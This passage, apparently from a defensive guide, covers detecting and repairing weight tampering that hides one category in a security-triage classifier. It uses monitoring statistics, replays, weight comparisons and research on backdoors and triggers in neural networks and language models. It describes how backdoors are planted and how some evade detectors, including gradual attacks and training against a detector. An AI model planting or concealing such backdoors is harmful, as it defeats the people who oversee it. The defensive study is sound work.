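It can take weeks to learn whether a closure was right. Until then, the auditor should leave the incident in its original sample and report the number of misses as a range. If T has one confirmed miss and three undecided cases, it has between one and four misses, which is reason enough to draw the extra 30 closures. The auditor should not drop undecided cases, because skilful intrusions take longer to recognise.

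In the sequential test, the team should enter results in the order of the draw, even if that means waiting. Investigators may confirm a miss within a day but take weeks to clear a harmless incident, so entering results as they arrive can put the misses in first and push the score too high. Misses that customers report belong on a separate list unless the incident was already in the sample, because they didn't come from a random draw.

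A second model can supplement a small number of human reviews. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test in this way. Suppose the second model labels 30% of the unreviewed closed T incidents as misses. Among the 20 that people reviewed, it labels 7 as misses (35%), while the reviewers find 5 (25%). The model overstates the rate by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 20%. In tests on images, language models and telecommunications, this method raised alarms earlier than human labels alone.

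The correction prevents a systematic error even if the second model is poor, though a poor one saves little work. Zhang and colleagues allow the deployed model to supply the extra labels. That wouldn't help with incidents a triage classifier closed, because its labels would all match its original decisions, leaving the human reviews as the only evidence.

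## Watch for changes that show before any review

Audits have to wait until people have read the incidents, but some signs of a hidden category appear within days of the tampering. A program can check for them without knowing which verdicts were right. The team can use these signs to decide which category to examine first, though they can't prove that anyone changed the weights.

### Count escalations in each category

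In a healthy month the classifier escalates 196 of T's 200 incidents that need escalation and about 178 of its 800 harmless ones, or 374 in all. After the tampering it escalates only 20 of the incidents that need it, and the total drops to 198.

Whether chance could explain the fall depends on the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number normally varies. If a category has *n* incidents and the classifier escalates a share *p* of them, the standard deviation is about √(*np*(1 − *p*)):

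- For T it is √(1,000 × 0.374 × 0.626) ≈ 15.3, so a fall of 176 is 11.5 standard deviations.
- For the whole service it is √(100,000 × 0.298 × 0.702) ≈ 145, so the same fall is only 1.2.

Chance alone produces a fall of 1.2 standard deviations or more in about one month in nine, so nobody would investigate the total. The fall in T is far too large to be chance, and the team can see it within a week. T's weekly escalations drop from about 87 to 46, a fall of 5.6 standard deviations.

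| What the change hides | T's escalations in a month | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing (healthy model) | 374 | 0 |
| Two T incidents with a trigger | 372 | 0.1 |
| One customer's T incidents | 348 | 1.7 |
| Nearly all of T's deserving incidents | 198 | 11.5 |
| The same, plus 160 harmless ones | 38 | 22 |

Splitting T's counts by customer makes the change in the third row easier to detect. If that customer sends 150 of T's incidents, its escalations fall from about 56 to 30, a drop of about 4.5 standard deviations. The team can't detect the trigger with any split of the counts.

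The formula assumes that incidents are independent, but real alerts arrive in bursts. Turcotte and colleagues found large daily spikes in Sophos' alerts, often because of failed de-duplication or misconfigured rules. Suppose a faulty rule adds 1,000 copies of one harmless T alert and the classifier closes them all. T's escalation rate falls from 37.4% to 18.7%, lower than under the tampering, although the classifier is working properly. The number of escalations stays at 374. In a quiet month, that number falls while the rate holds steady. Tampering lowers both, so the team should track both.

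### Compare the scores as well

An attacker who only wants to delay T incidents can lower their scores without closing any. The escalation rate then stays the same, but the distribution of T's scores changes.

A common measure of such a change is the population stability index (PSI). It divides the scores into bands and adds up, over all bands:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

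*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a PSI above 0.2 as the usual industry alarm. That alarm could miss the loss of T. With two bands, one on each side of the threshold, T's PSI is 0.16 and the whole service's is about 0.00001. More bands would raise T's PSI, perhaps past 0.2, but in a category with only 20 incidents, ten bands give a PSI of roughly 0.45 by chance alone. Each category therefore needs an alarm limit based on its own history.

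Solozobov also used 1.37 million loans to test what such monitors can't detect. When he changed which loans went bad but left the borrowers' recorded features alone, every monitor showed exactly zero change, because the monitors use only the features and the scores, and neither had changed. Tampering with weights changes the scores even if the incidents and the right answers stay the same, so score monitoring is better suited to detecting tampering than to detecting the problem Solozobov studied. Score monitoring can't help if the model was already bad at T on its first day, unless the team compares the model with the previous version.

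### A missing category can look like good news

T's escalations may fall because fewer real T incidents are happening. A well-known method estimates how many there are, but it gives the wrong answer if someone has changed the model.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia classifier that normally flags 0.1% of patients but flags 5% in January. To find the true rate of pneumonia without waiting for diagnoses, they assume label shift, which means that the disease has become more or less common but patients with it look the same as before. The classifier's error rates for sick and healthy patients then stay the same, so they can work out the true rate from its output.

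The calculation for T needs two error rates from the healthy period. The classifier escalated 98% of deserving incidents and 22.2% of harmless ones. If a share *q* of this month's incidents deserve escalation, then:

escalation rate = 0.98*q* + 0.222(1 − *q*)

so *q* = (escalation rate − 0.222) ÷ 0.758

In a healthy month the escalation rate is 37.4%, which correctly gives *q* = 20%, or 200 deserving incidents. With more than two classes, the same calculation uses the full confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each verdict to incidents of each true class.

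Now suppose tampering hides half of T's deserving incidents. Compare that with a month in which real incidents became rarer:

| | Deserving incidents | Missed | Escalations | Estimate of deserving incidents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Healthy month | 200 | 4 | 374 | 200 |
| Tampering hides half | 200 | 100 | 278 | 73 |
| Fewer real incidents | 73 | 1 or 2 | 278 | 73 |

The last two rows have the same number of escalations, so the method gives the same estimate for both. For the tampered month, it estimates that real T incidents have fallen by nearly two-thirds and that the classifier is missing one or two of them, when it is missing 100. The estimate is wrong because the method assumes the classifier has not changed. Lipton and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and it is reasonable in their setting.

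If the tampering hides 180 incidents, the estimate is −32. Software that replaces negative estimates with zero will report that T had no real incidents. The team should keep the negative number because it can indicate tampering. Even if every T incident were harmless, the healthy classifier would escalate about 222 of them. A count of 198 is 1.9 standard deviations below that, which is suspicious but not conclusive. A count of 38 is 14 standard deviations below, and no fall in real incidents could explain it.

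Collecting more unlabelled data isn't enough to identify the pattern of true labels behind it. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that this requires a further assumption linking the old data to the new.

Correcting a performance estimate for the wrong cause can make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening can drop because people listen less or because a faulty database join fills in zeros. One method assumes that customers' behaviour changed. Its estimate of the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was off by 0.01 when that was true and by 0.16 when the join had failed. Assuming no change in performance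 would have been off by only 0.09 when the join failed. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.05 when the join failed and by 0.41 when behaviour changed. Leest and colleagues considered only these two causes, and a changed model would be a third.

If the live model escalates only 278 T incidents in a month, real incidents could have become rarer or someone could have tampered with the model. To find out which, the team can run the same incidents through the trusted copy, which will also escalate about 278 if real incidents became rarer, but about 374 if someone tampered with the live model. The team can also read 20 of the month's closed T incidents. The chance of finding at least one miss is 95% if the model was tampered with and 4% if real incidents became rarer.

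### Ask a second model and a few simple rules

A customer who buys triage as a service may have no trusted copy of the classifier. A second model can partly replace that copy, even if it is less accurate than the classifier.

Suppose the second model would escalate 80% of deserving T incidents and 25% of harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first model's. The number to watch is the share of closed T incidents that the second model would have escalated:

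| Month | Share of closed T incidents the second model would escalate |
|---|---:|
| Healthy | 25% |
| Fewer real incidents | 25% |
| Tampering hides half | 33% |
| Tampering hides nearly all | 37% |

Unlike the escalation rate, this share doesn't change when real incidents become rarer. With about 720 closures in the month, the rise from 25% to 33% is more than four standard deviations. In practice, two models tend to make mistakes on the same incidents, so the team has to measure the normal share before it can set a limit.

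The second model should have a separate origin. Solozobov notes that comparing models won't reveal degradation if they all degrade in the same way, as two models trained on the same poisoned labels probably would. Two models that both use AACT's investigation rates would also share any error in those rates. Separate write access matters as much, because someone who can write to both models can change both.

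Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this kind of check on classifiers that detect harmful text. An attack altered 49 harmful inputs so that the main classifier passed them. Comparing its scores with those of a second classifier flagged 37 of these inputs, or 46 with the best second classifier. The rest fooled both classifiers. The attack changed the inputs to both classifiers, whereas tampering with one model's weights leaves the incident and the other model unchanged. Comparing scores may therefore work better against weight tampering, but the experiment didn't test that.

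Simple rules are easier to protect than a second model because anyone can read them. For example, a rule might flag every unfamiliar sign-in that follows a password reset. If that rule matches 60 deserving and 10 harmless T incidents a month, the healthy classifier closes about 9 of those 70, while the tampered one closes about 62.

Rules can do surprisingly well. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on 1.59 million alerts in which staff could review about a quarter of the alert groups. Ranking the groups by alert count found 42.4% of those linked to an attack, while the paper's own model found 6.0%. The model's input was little more than alert signatures and rough counts, so the comparison favours the rule. Turcotte and colleagues' baseline used only the share of a category's alerts that analysts had recently marked malicious. On public data, the baseline missed 12.4% of malicious alerts and AACT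 missed 9.0%, with both removing the same share of the queue.

A defender who uses that baseline should freeze its values before each new model release. Otherwise the hidden category's baseline rate will fall along with its escalations, and the rule's results will soon match the tampered model's.

### Estimates of accuracy without labels

Several recent methods are meant to detect a failing model before anyone knows the right answers. Most were built for changes in the incoming data, and they work poorly when someone changes the model and the errors fall in one category.

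Some methods estimate average accuracy. *Suitability Filter* (2025), for example, tests whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's unlabelled data has dropped below its known test accuracy. Hiding T barely changes overall accuracy, so even a perfect estimate would not raise an alarm.

Other methods rely on the model's own confidence. If incidents with a score of 0.05 deserve escalation 5% of the time, adding up the scores of the closed incidents gives the expected number of misses. But if the tampered model gives T's 180 hidden incidents a score of 0.05 each, the sum counts them as only 9 misses. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses a small additional model to make a separate estimate for each verdict, but warns that the result holds only while that model's scores match current traffic. Zhang and colleagues object to purely label-free methods because the calibration assumptions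 behind them are hard to validate.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict where the first one makes errors. They tested it on subgroups by removing most examples of one group from the training data, then gradually bringing the group back. The second model was a weak predictor, but it flagged between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases, and usually fewer than a quarter of its flags were wrong. So the method can detect a growing subgroup that the first model handles badly. It would not detect tampering, because it predicts errors from the incident alone, and its output would not change if the incidents stayed the same and only the weights changed.

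In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead sample many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and measure how often they disagree with its main prediction. With 50 unlabelled cases, this method detected a failure on tissue images from other hospitals 99% of the time. On heart disease records it did so 69% of the time, with wide variation between runs. But all the versions share the model's earlier layers and come from the same file, so an attacker who edits that file can change the versions along with the main prediction.

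Other methods look for the affected subgroup directly. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) note that decay is rarely uniform, and they scan for subgroups where performance has dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to changes in the data or the outcomes and don't consider tampering. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) still list finding the affected subgroup as an open problem. Triage services have an advantage because the detector sorts incidents into categories before the model sees them.

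### Keep a record of misses that surface later

Some misses come to light without an audit, when a customer reports a break-in, an analyst reopens a closed case, or someone finds the damage. This can take a long time. Solozobov says that in fraud detection it takes 30 to 180 days to learn whether a decision was right.

Each late discovery should go on a list with its source category, closure date, model version and how it came to light. If 5% of misses surface within 30 days of closure, a healthy T produces about one late discovery every five months, while the tampered T produces about nine for each month of closures. Three from the same month of closures are enough to raise an alarm, since a healthy T would produce that many only about once in 870 months.

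The team should compare closures over the same length of time, such as the March and April closures that surfaced within 30 days of being closed. Otherwise the latest month looks best, because its misses have had the least time to surface. The list also helps explain a fall in escalations. If real T incidents have become rarer, late discoveries should fall too, but under tampering they rise.

A break-in that set off no alert belongs on a separate list, because it is evidence about the detectors. A new reporting form can also raise the number of discoveries without a change in the model, but it would probably do so in many categories at once.

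### Set the alarm limits

With 50 categories and weekly checks, a team makes 2,600 comparisons a year. If it raises an alarm whenever a category's escalations fall three standard deviations below normal, chance causes about 3.5 false alarms a year. A threshold of four standard deviations reduces that to about one every 12 years and still catches the tampered T in its first full week 97% of the time.

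These figures assume that escalations vary only as much as the formula predicts, so it is safer to measure the variation from past weeks. If T's escalations normally vary twice as much, one bad week is a fall of only 2.8 standard deviations, and the team may need most of a month to be sure. A small category may never give a clear signal. With 20 incidents a month and T's rates, losing nearly all the escalations that were deserved is a fall of about 1.6 standard deviations.

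Services with thousands of categories need a different kind of limit. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the share of alarms that are false, instead of trying to avoid every false alarm. When totals are very large, almost any difference is statistically significant. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for a shift gave a highly significant result, but none of the shifts mattered in practice. An alarm should therefore also require a minimum size of change.

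#### Seasonal swings

Many kinds of incident vary with the time of year. Dolin and colleagues give seasonal flu as an example, and fraudulent tax emails would be another. Suppose T's healthy escalation rate varies smoothly between 30% in summer and 45% in winter. If the team uses winter as its reference, an ordinary summer looks like a fall of almost ten standard deviations.

Pooling the whole year avoids that false alarm but weakens the test. The seasonal swing raises the standard deviation from 1.5 percentage points to about 5.5, so the fall caused by tampering measures 3.2 standard deviations instead of 11.5. An alarm set at four standard deviations would usually miss it.

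Comparing each month with the same month in earlier years is better, if the service has enough history. Running the same incidents through the trusted copy is better still, because the season affects both models equally. Solozobov's loan data support this. When he measured against a fixed starting period, ordinary change over the years eventually pushed his combined warning score to its maximum, but comparing altered and unaltered data from the same period still revealed the faults he had added.

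#### Changes made in small steps

An attacker could hide T gradually over a year, with twelve changes that each conceal about 15 more incidents a month. Each change lowers T's escalations by about one standard deviation, so a team that compares each month with the previous one sees nothing unusual, because its baseline falls along with the escalations.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025) applies statistical process control, which comes from factory quality checks, to models whose true labels arrive late. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a standard tool in statistical process control, suits slow changes. Each month the team measures how many standard deviations T's escalations are below a fixed reference, subtracts an allowance of 0.5, and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. The team raises an alarm when the total passes 5.

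| Month | T's escalations | Fall from the previous month | Standard deviations below the reference | Running total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 359 | 15 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 345 | 15 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 330 | 15 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 315 | 15 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 301 | 15 | 4.8 | 11.9 |

On average, the chart signals in month 4, one month earlier than a simple limit of four standard deviations. Across 50 categories, it gives a false alarm about once every 18 months. By the end of month 4, the slow attack has hidden about 147 incidents, compared with 41 in the first week of the sudden attack. Dolin and colleagues name gradual decline within subgroups as another open problem. A seasonal category makes it harder, because the fixed reference has to account for seasonal changes without also adjusting to the attack's effects.

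The slow attack, however, gives a digest check twelve chances to find an altered file, because each step needs a new one. An insider might avoid detection by hiding each step in an ordinary monthly release. Before approving a release, the reviewer should therefore compare its T scores with last month's and with those of a version approved at least a year earlier.

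## Find the cause of a missing class, and repair the damage

Altered weights, a broken feature, a new threshold or a real fall in incidents can all set off the alarm that category T has stopped reaching staff. The quickest way to tell them apart is a replay, in which the team runs the same stored incidents through the live service and the trusted copy and compares the scores.

Suppose the team replays T's 1,000 incidents from the last healthy month, when the service escalated 374 of them. There are three likely results:

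- The trusted copy escalates 374 and the live service 198. The incidents are identical, so something in the live service has changed.
- Both escalate 374. The live service still handles old incidents correctly, which points to drift or to bad labels on recent incidents.
- Both escalate about 198. The current version already had the flaw when the organisation approved it.

### Replay features from before the trouble began

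Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* recommends running a new model and the current one on the same queries to see how much their results differ. It also advises comparing a model with itself, which should show little or no difference. For a replay, the team can reuse the tolerance it measured for the known-case tests.

The replay should use the features that the service logged when it first scored each incident. Google warns that if features come from a table, a change in the table can change the model's prediction for the same document. The problem is severe in a design like AACT's, where the main features are recent investigation rates, because a month of wrong closures lowers T's rate. Replaying a T incident with the lower rate may produce a low score from the trusted copy too, which would hide the tampering. The features therefore have to date from before the first bad month.

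### Work through the causes in order

A replay of logged features tests only the model. The steps below also cover the rest of the path from detector to verdict. Each step assumes that the earlier ones found nothing.

1. Count T incidents at the detector and again at the classifier. If the detector raised 1,000 and the classifier scored 300, a suppression rule or a broken connection removed the rest.
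2. Replay the logged features through every live server and the trusted copy. If the scores differ by more than the noise, the live model is not the approved one.
3. Run the raw incidents through the live feature code and the approved feature code. If the resulting rows of numbers differ, the fault is in the code or in a table it reads.
4. Compare verdicts for incidents with the same score. If T incidents now close at scores that used to escalate them, someone has changed the threshold, the calibration or the label map.
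5. Rescore recent T incidents with T's investigation rates set back to their earlier values. If the scores recover, wrong dismissals or a flood of false alarms have distorted the rates.
6. Have people read a sample of recently closed T incidents. If hardly any deserved escalation, real T incidents have become rarer. If many did, the approved model can't recognise them, because the incidents have changed, an attacker is rewording them, or the model learned from bad labels.

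Cloudflare (2025) described a fault like those step 3 checks for. The company uses a classifier to score web requests for signs of automated traffic. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of the classifier's feature file. Servers with the newer proxy software failed with visible errors, while those with the older software kept running but gave every request a score of zero. A triage service with the same fault could close every incident without producing an error message.

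Cloudflare's staff first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again and, by coincidence, the company's status page went down at the same time. Only part of the database had received the change, so the file the system produced every five minutes was sometimes good and sometimes bad. A fault that comes and goes is therefore weak evidence of an intruder.

Step 3 is possible only if the organisation has prepared for it. Almeida, writing for the bank Nubank, says this requires a log of the features behind every live score and a program that can regenerate the training data for any range of dates.

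If step 2 finds a difference, an engineer may have deployed a legitimate update without recording it. An insider who tampered with the weights would give the same explanation, so the engineer's word isn't enough. A real training run should have left a log and an output file whose digest matches the live model's. Even if both exist, the team has to find out why T's scores fell, because legitimate retraining can also damage a category.

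### Compare the two weight files

To compare two versions of a model, the team subtracts each trusted value from the live value in the same position. The pattern of differences suggests how the change came about:

| What differs | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No weights, but the digest | A change to the computation graph, label map or file description | Compare those parts line by line |
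| A few values | A direct edit or a memory fault | Find out which incidents' scores depend on them |
| One layer | Further training of that layer, or an edit aimed at one category | Restore the layer in a test copy and rescore T |
| Nearly every value, slightly | Retraining or a new conversion | Look for the job that produced the file |
| Everything, including the layer sizes or the number of trees | A different model or an old release | Check the digest against all earlier releases |

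Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, repaired small faulty networks by direct editing and by further training. Direct edits changed a median of 3 of the 433 values and never more than 53, while further training changed at least 378 and often all 433. Finding that most values have changed doesn't rule out tampering, because an attacker with enough access can also retrain the whole model to hide T.

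In a tree model, the team can list the altered leaves and look up which stored incidents reach them. If nearly all of them belong to T, someone probably chose those leaves because they affect T. In a neural network, the team can restore the trusted weights in a test copy of the live model, one layer at a time, until T's scores recover.

That test is necessary because the most suspicious-looking weights may not be the cause. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found clear traces of planted triggers in certain layers of small language models, but restoring all the examined weights left the trigger working 97% of the time.

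### When there is no trusted copy

Some organisations never stored a copy of the approved model, and many customers of triage suppliers cannot get one. They should first look in backups for an old release, since any version from before the first bad month allows a comparison. If they find none, they can test the live model against written rules or search its weights for signs of a planted flaw, both of which Nusrat and Nusrat tried.

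The networks screened requests for radiotherapy of the head and neck. Each network read eight numbers, such as the requested dose and the volume of jawbone inside the treatment area, and sent the request either to automated planning or to a physicist. A written protocol required escalation to a physicist if any of four rules applied, for example if the dose limit for the spinal cord was lower than the patient's anatomy allowed.

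Nusrat and Nusrat used training data to plant six kinds of flaw in networks, and trained three networks with each. Four of the flaws hid a rule. During training, the hidden rule applied only to requests where another rule also applied, so the network could get every case right without learning the hidden one. When only the hidden rule applied, the networks missed at least 98% of requests for three of the rules and 54% to 68% for the fourth. Losing a rule this way is much like losing category T.

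The fifth flaw shifted the spinal cord threshold by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. The sixth was a trigger. In the training data, requests with a missing body structure were labelled for automated planning if the treatment area measured between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

The auditor, a language model called Claude Opus 5.5, received the protocol and the weights as text. It had no data or tools and could not run code. It had to decide whether each network followed the protocol, describe any departure and return corrected weights. Nusrat and Nusrat then tested its claims and repairs on about 420,000 requests.

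| Planted flaw | Named by the language model | Found by a simple weight statistic | Found by testing against the protocol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One rule hidden | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trigger | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All | 16 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The language model's edits removed all 16 flaws it named, and 14 of the edits broke no correct decision in the test. With so few networks, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 97%.

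The auditor did much worse on networks with nothing wrong. Of five healthy networks, it cleared only two without being forced to answer. It cleared a third after running out of time, and called that verdict tentative. For the fourth, it reported a flaw that didn't exist, and its proposed edit would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. A safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, which may have made the result worse. Nusrat and Nusrat still consider this the most important result, because an auditor that can't recognise a sound model can't approve one for use.

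The language model also sometimes found one flaw and missed another. It named the hidden rule in each of four early networks, but none of the audits mentioned a second flaw, which nobody had planted. When a missing structure was the only reason to escalate a request, these networks failed to escalate it about a quarter of the time.

#### Simple statistics and written rules

The weight statistics needed no language model. If a network ignores a rule, its first layer tends to have small weights on the inputs that only this rule uses. Nusrat and Nusrat measured the size of those weights for each rule and picked the rule with the smallest weights. This identified the hidden rule in every network that had one.

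It missed the shifted threshold, so they used another statistic for that. Some first-layer units compare the lowest achievable spinal cord dose with the requested limit. Such a unit switches on when the shortfall reaches

−10 × bias ÷ weight

gray, where the 10 comes from the way the inputs are scaled. With a bias of −0.26 and a weight of 1, that is 2.6 gray. In the three altered networks, the earliest unit switched on at between 2.5 and 2.7 gray, compared with 0.03 or less in the others.

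Nusrat and Nusrat chose both statistics knowing which flaws they had planted, while the language model had to work out what to look for. In a real investigation, nobody knows the type of flaw in advance, so the statistics would probably do worse than in the table.

Nusrat and Nusrat's simplest method worked best. They wrote the protocol as code and compared its decisions with the networks' on 399,528 requests. Testing all 21 networks in the main experiment took 0.4 seconds. Healthy networks made at most 3 errors, those with a trigger made 354 to 473, and the rest made more than 10,000. The test left out the requests that the trigger was meant to affect, but it still identified the networks with a trigger because planting it had also caused errors on other requests.

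A triage team seldom has a complete set of rules, but it can usually list some kinds of incident that must always be escalated, such as an unfamiliar sign-in to an administrator's account just after a password reset. It can then generate thousands of artificial incidents of each kind and run them through a test copy of the live model.

### Reading the weights of larger networks

A triage classifier may have thousands or billions of weights, and its correct behaviour depends on real incidents that no short protocol describes. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving the language model GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems about small networks and letting it write programs and run each network up to 50 times. The language model identified 108 of 121 planted faults and repaired 84 of 138 damaged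 networks.

It solved all 448 problems whose answer followed from the weights alone. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned from data, and 228 of those also depended on how the network treated real data that it couldn't see. Among the repair problems, it solved all 59 where the weights alone were enough and 25 of the 79 where they weren't. Hiding T in a trained classifier belongs to the harder group. The later version 6.2 did much better on a selection of the hardest problems, so these figures may soon be out of date.

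*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a language model trained specifically to read weights. The researchers trained it on networks of about 2,000 weights with harmless defects, then tested it on planted triggers it had never seen. Its AUC was 0.93 for the standard type of trigger and 0.81 across four types (0.5 is chance). A fixed statistic did slightly better on the standard type but was no better than chance on a faint trigger.

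Kabra and colleagues' detection tool flagged 20% of the clean networks at a setting that caught 94% of the standard triggers. If one model in 100 is tampered with, only about one flagged model in 22 is a real case. A flag raises the chance of tampering to about 82% if other evidence has already put it at 50%. The tool is therefore more useful in an investigation than for routine screening.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, sum up a multi-year programme by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. They conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when clean reference models are available, and much worse on large, complex ones. Searching for a triggering input was more successful but needed far more computing. They also found that models develop similar weaknesses on their own, for instance by associating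 cows with grass, so a suspicious weakness does not prove that someone planted it.

#### Finding the trigger in a language model

An organisation that fine-tuned a public language model may still be able to get a clean copy of the base model. Khilar's method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each word or part of a word in the vocabulary. Different fine-tunes of one base model change much the same things, and rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so Khilar compares each score with its normal range in about five ordinary fine-tunes.

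The method's top result was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary test cases, such as "ledger" from the phrase "Quartz ledger:". But it never worked when the attacker trained the model to keep the method's score low, and that training didn't weaken the trigger at all. The largest model tested had half a billion weights. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65, not far above guessing, at 7 billion.

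Microsoft's trigger scanner runs the suspect model and looks for training examples that the model has memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with up to 14 billion weights and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic premise on a different hidden behaviour. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to that behaviour, though comparison with other models made this text stand out. The scanner may also be of little use against direct weight edits, which involve no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

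### Some triggers can't be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, describes two kinds of trigger that no efficient method will find, and they defeat different checks.

An attacker can backdoor any model by adding a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature and changes the verdict if it finds one. Nobody can feasibly produce such an input without the attacker's private key, so testing will not find a case where the altered model behaves differently from the original. The component can survive further training, but someone who reads the weights might notice it.

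The other kind also defeats a defender who can read every weight and has the training data. The attacker uses the normal training program and alters only the random numbers it starts from. To tell the resulting model from an untampered one, the defender would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer.

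*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to a class of deep networks for which even unlimited computing power isn't enough to reliably distinguish an altered model from an unaltered one. The networks must start with a fixed layer of random weights that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The attacker receives a secret change that can be added to any input and hardly affects the output. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) acknowledges that the 2022 proofs don't carry over directly to modern networks trained in the usual way, and offers undetectability for those networks only as a conjecture.

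Decision trees may be easier to defend. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who receives one input at a time and must decide whether it activates a trigger. If all inputs are equally likely and the attacker can't choose the trigger, the defender can do this for a decision tree in the time it takes to run the tree once. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general programs. Real incidents are far from equally likely, and AACT adds up the outputs of many trees, so the result doesn't apply directly to triage.

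None of these proofs shows how an attacker could hide the whole of T, because an undetectable trigger must leave ordinary decisions almost unchanged, and a missing category produces misses that an audit can find. But the proofs do mean that finding nothing wrong in a suspect model's weights doesn't prove that nobody tampered with it. An organisation without a trusted copy should train a replacement itself and generate the random starting numbers rather than accept them from a supplier.

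### Preserve the evidence, then restore

Before anyone restarts or redeploys the service, which would erase a change made only in memory, the team should copy:

- the weights in each server's memory and on its disk
- the registry, deployment and access logs
- the feature code, thresholds and label map in use
- the logged features and scores for the whole period under suspicion

The team should record a digest of each copy and store everything where the model's administrators can't change it. Until the repair is complete, people should read every T incident. In the running example, this adds about 27 incidents a day to what staff already read, an increase of less than 3%.

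Next, the team should block whatever wrote the bad file. Cloudflare stopped its system from producing and distributing new feature files before it installed an old one that worked. Otherwise the next automatic run could have replaced the good file within minutes. A triage team should suspend the retraining and deployment jobs and withdraw any credentials the attacker may have used. It can then install the trusted copy, check the digest on every server and repeat the replay. If the approved version was flawed, the team has to go back to an earlier one.

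Repairing the live model is riskier than replacing it. After Khilar gave models with a trigger one round of further training on clean data, the trigger still worked 99% of the time. Further training repaired all 18 of Nusrat and Nusrat's flawed networks, but the training data included correctly labelled examples of the cases the networks got wrong. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't supply such examples. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

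Small edits can also go wrong. Some of the language model's repairs to the clinical networks used weights of 100,000 or more. These worked in the test but failed in 16-bit arithmetic, which many services use for speed. In most of the failures, the network's score became undefined and every request went to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. A repaired model therefore needs testing in the number format it will run in.

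If the team knows the trigger phrase but has no clean model yet, it can send every incident containing the phrase to a person. Khilar tested a similar approach on six models, deleting the recovered part of the phrase from the input. The trigger's success rate fell from 100% to an average of 5%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Reopen what the model closed

To find when the damage began, the team can rescore logged T incidents with the trusted copy and look for the first day the scores differ. If the altered model stayed in place once installed, the team can start in the middle of the suspect period and keep halving it, which takes seven comparisons to find the day in a 90-day period. If the altered model was in place only some of the time, the team has to rescore every incident. If the registry log suggests a different start date, the earlier of the two is safer.

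Suppose the tampering lasted three months. Each month, the altered model closed 180 T incidents that deserved escalation, 4 of which the healthy model would also have closed. Rescoring the closed incidents with the trusted copy identifies the other 3 × 176 = 528. At 8.5 minutes each, staff need about 75 hours to review them. If the tampering also closed 160 harmless T incidents a month, staff have 1,008 to reopen and review, which takes about 143 hours.

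As in the replay, the team should rescore these incidents with T's investigation rates from the last healthy month.

The 528 incidents don't include 12 deserving ones that both models miss. To find those, staff would have to read all 2,406 closed T incidents, which would take about 340 hours. That may be worthwhile if T covers stolen administrator passwords. The team should also rescore the closures in every other category, since a cluster of changed verdicts there could reveal side effects or a second target.

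Staff should start with the incidents that may still be doing harm. A password stolen ten weeks ago may still work, so an old incident can be more urgent than a new one whose account is already locked. If a reopened incident turns out to be part of a break-in, investigators should check all other activity on the same accounts and machines, including incidents the trusted copy would also have closed.

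### Retrain without the damaged records

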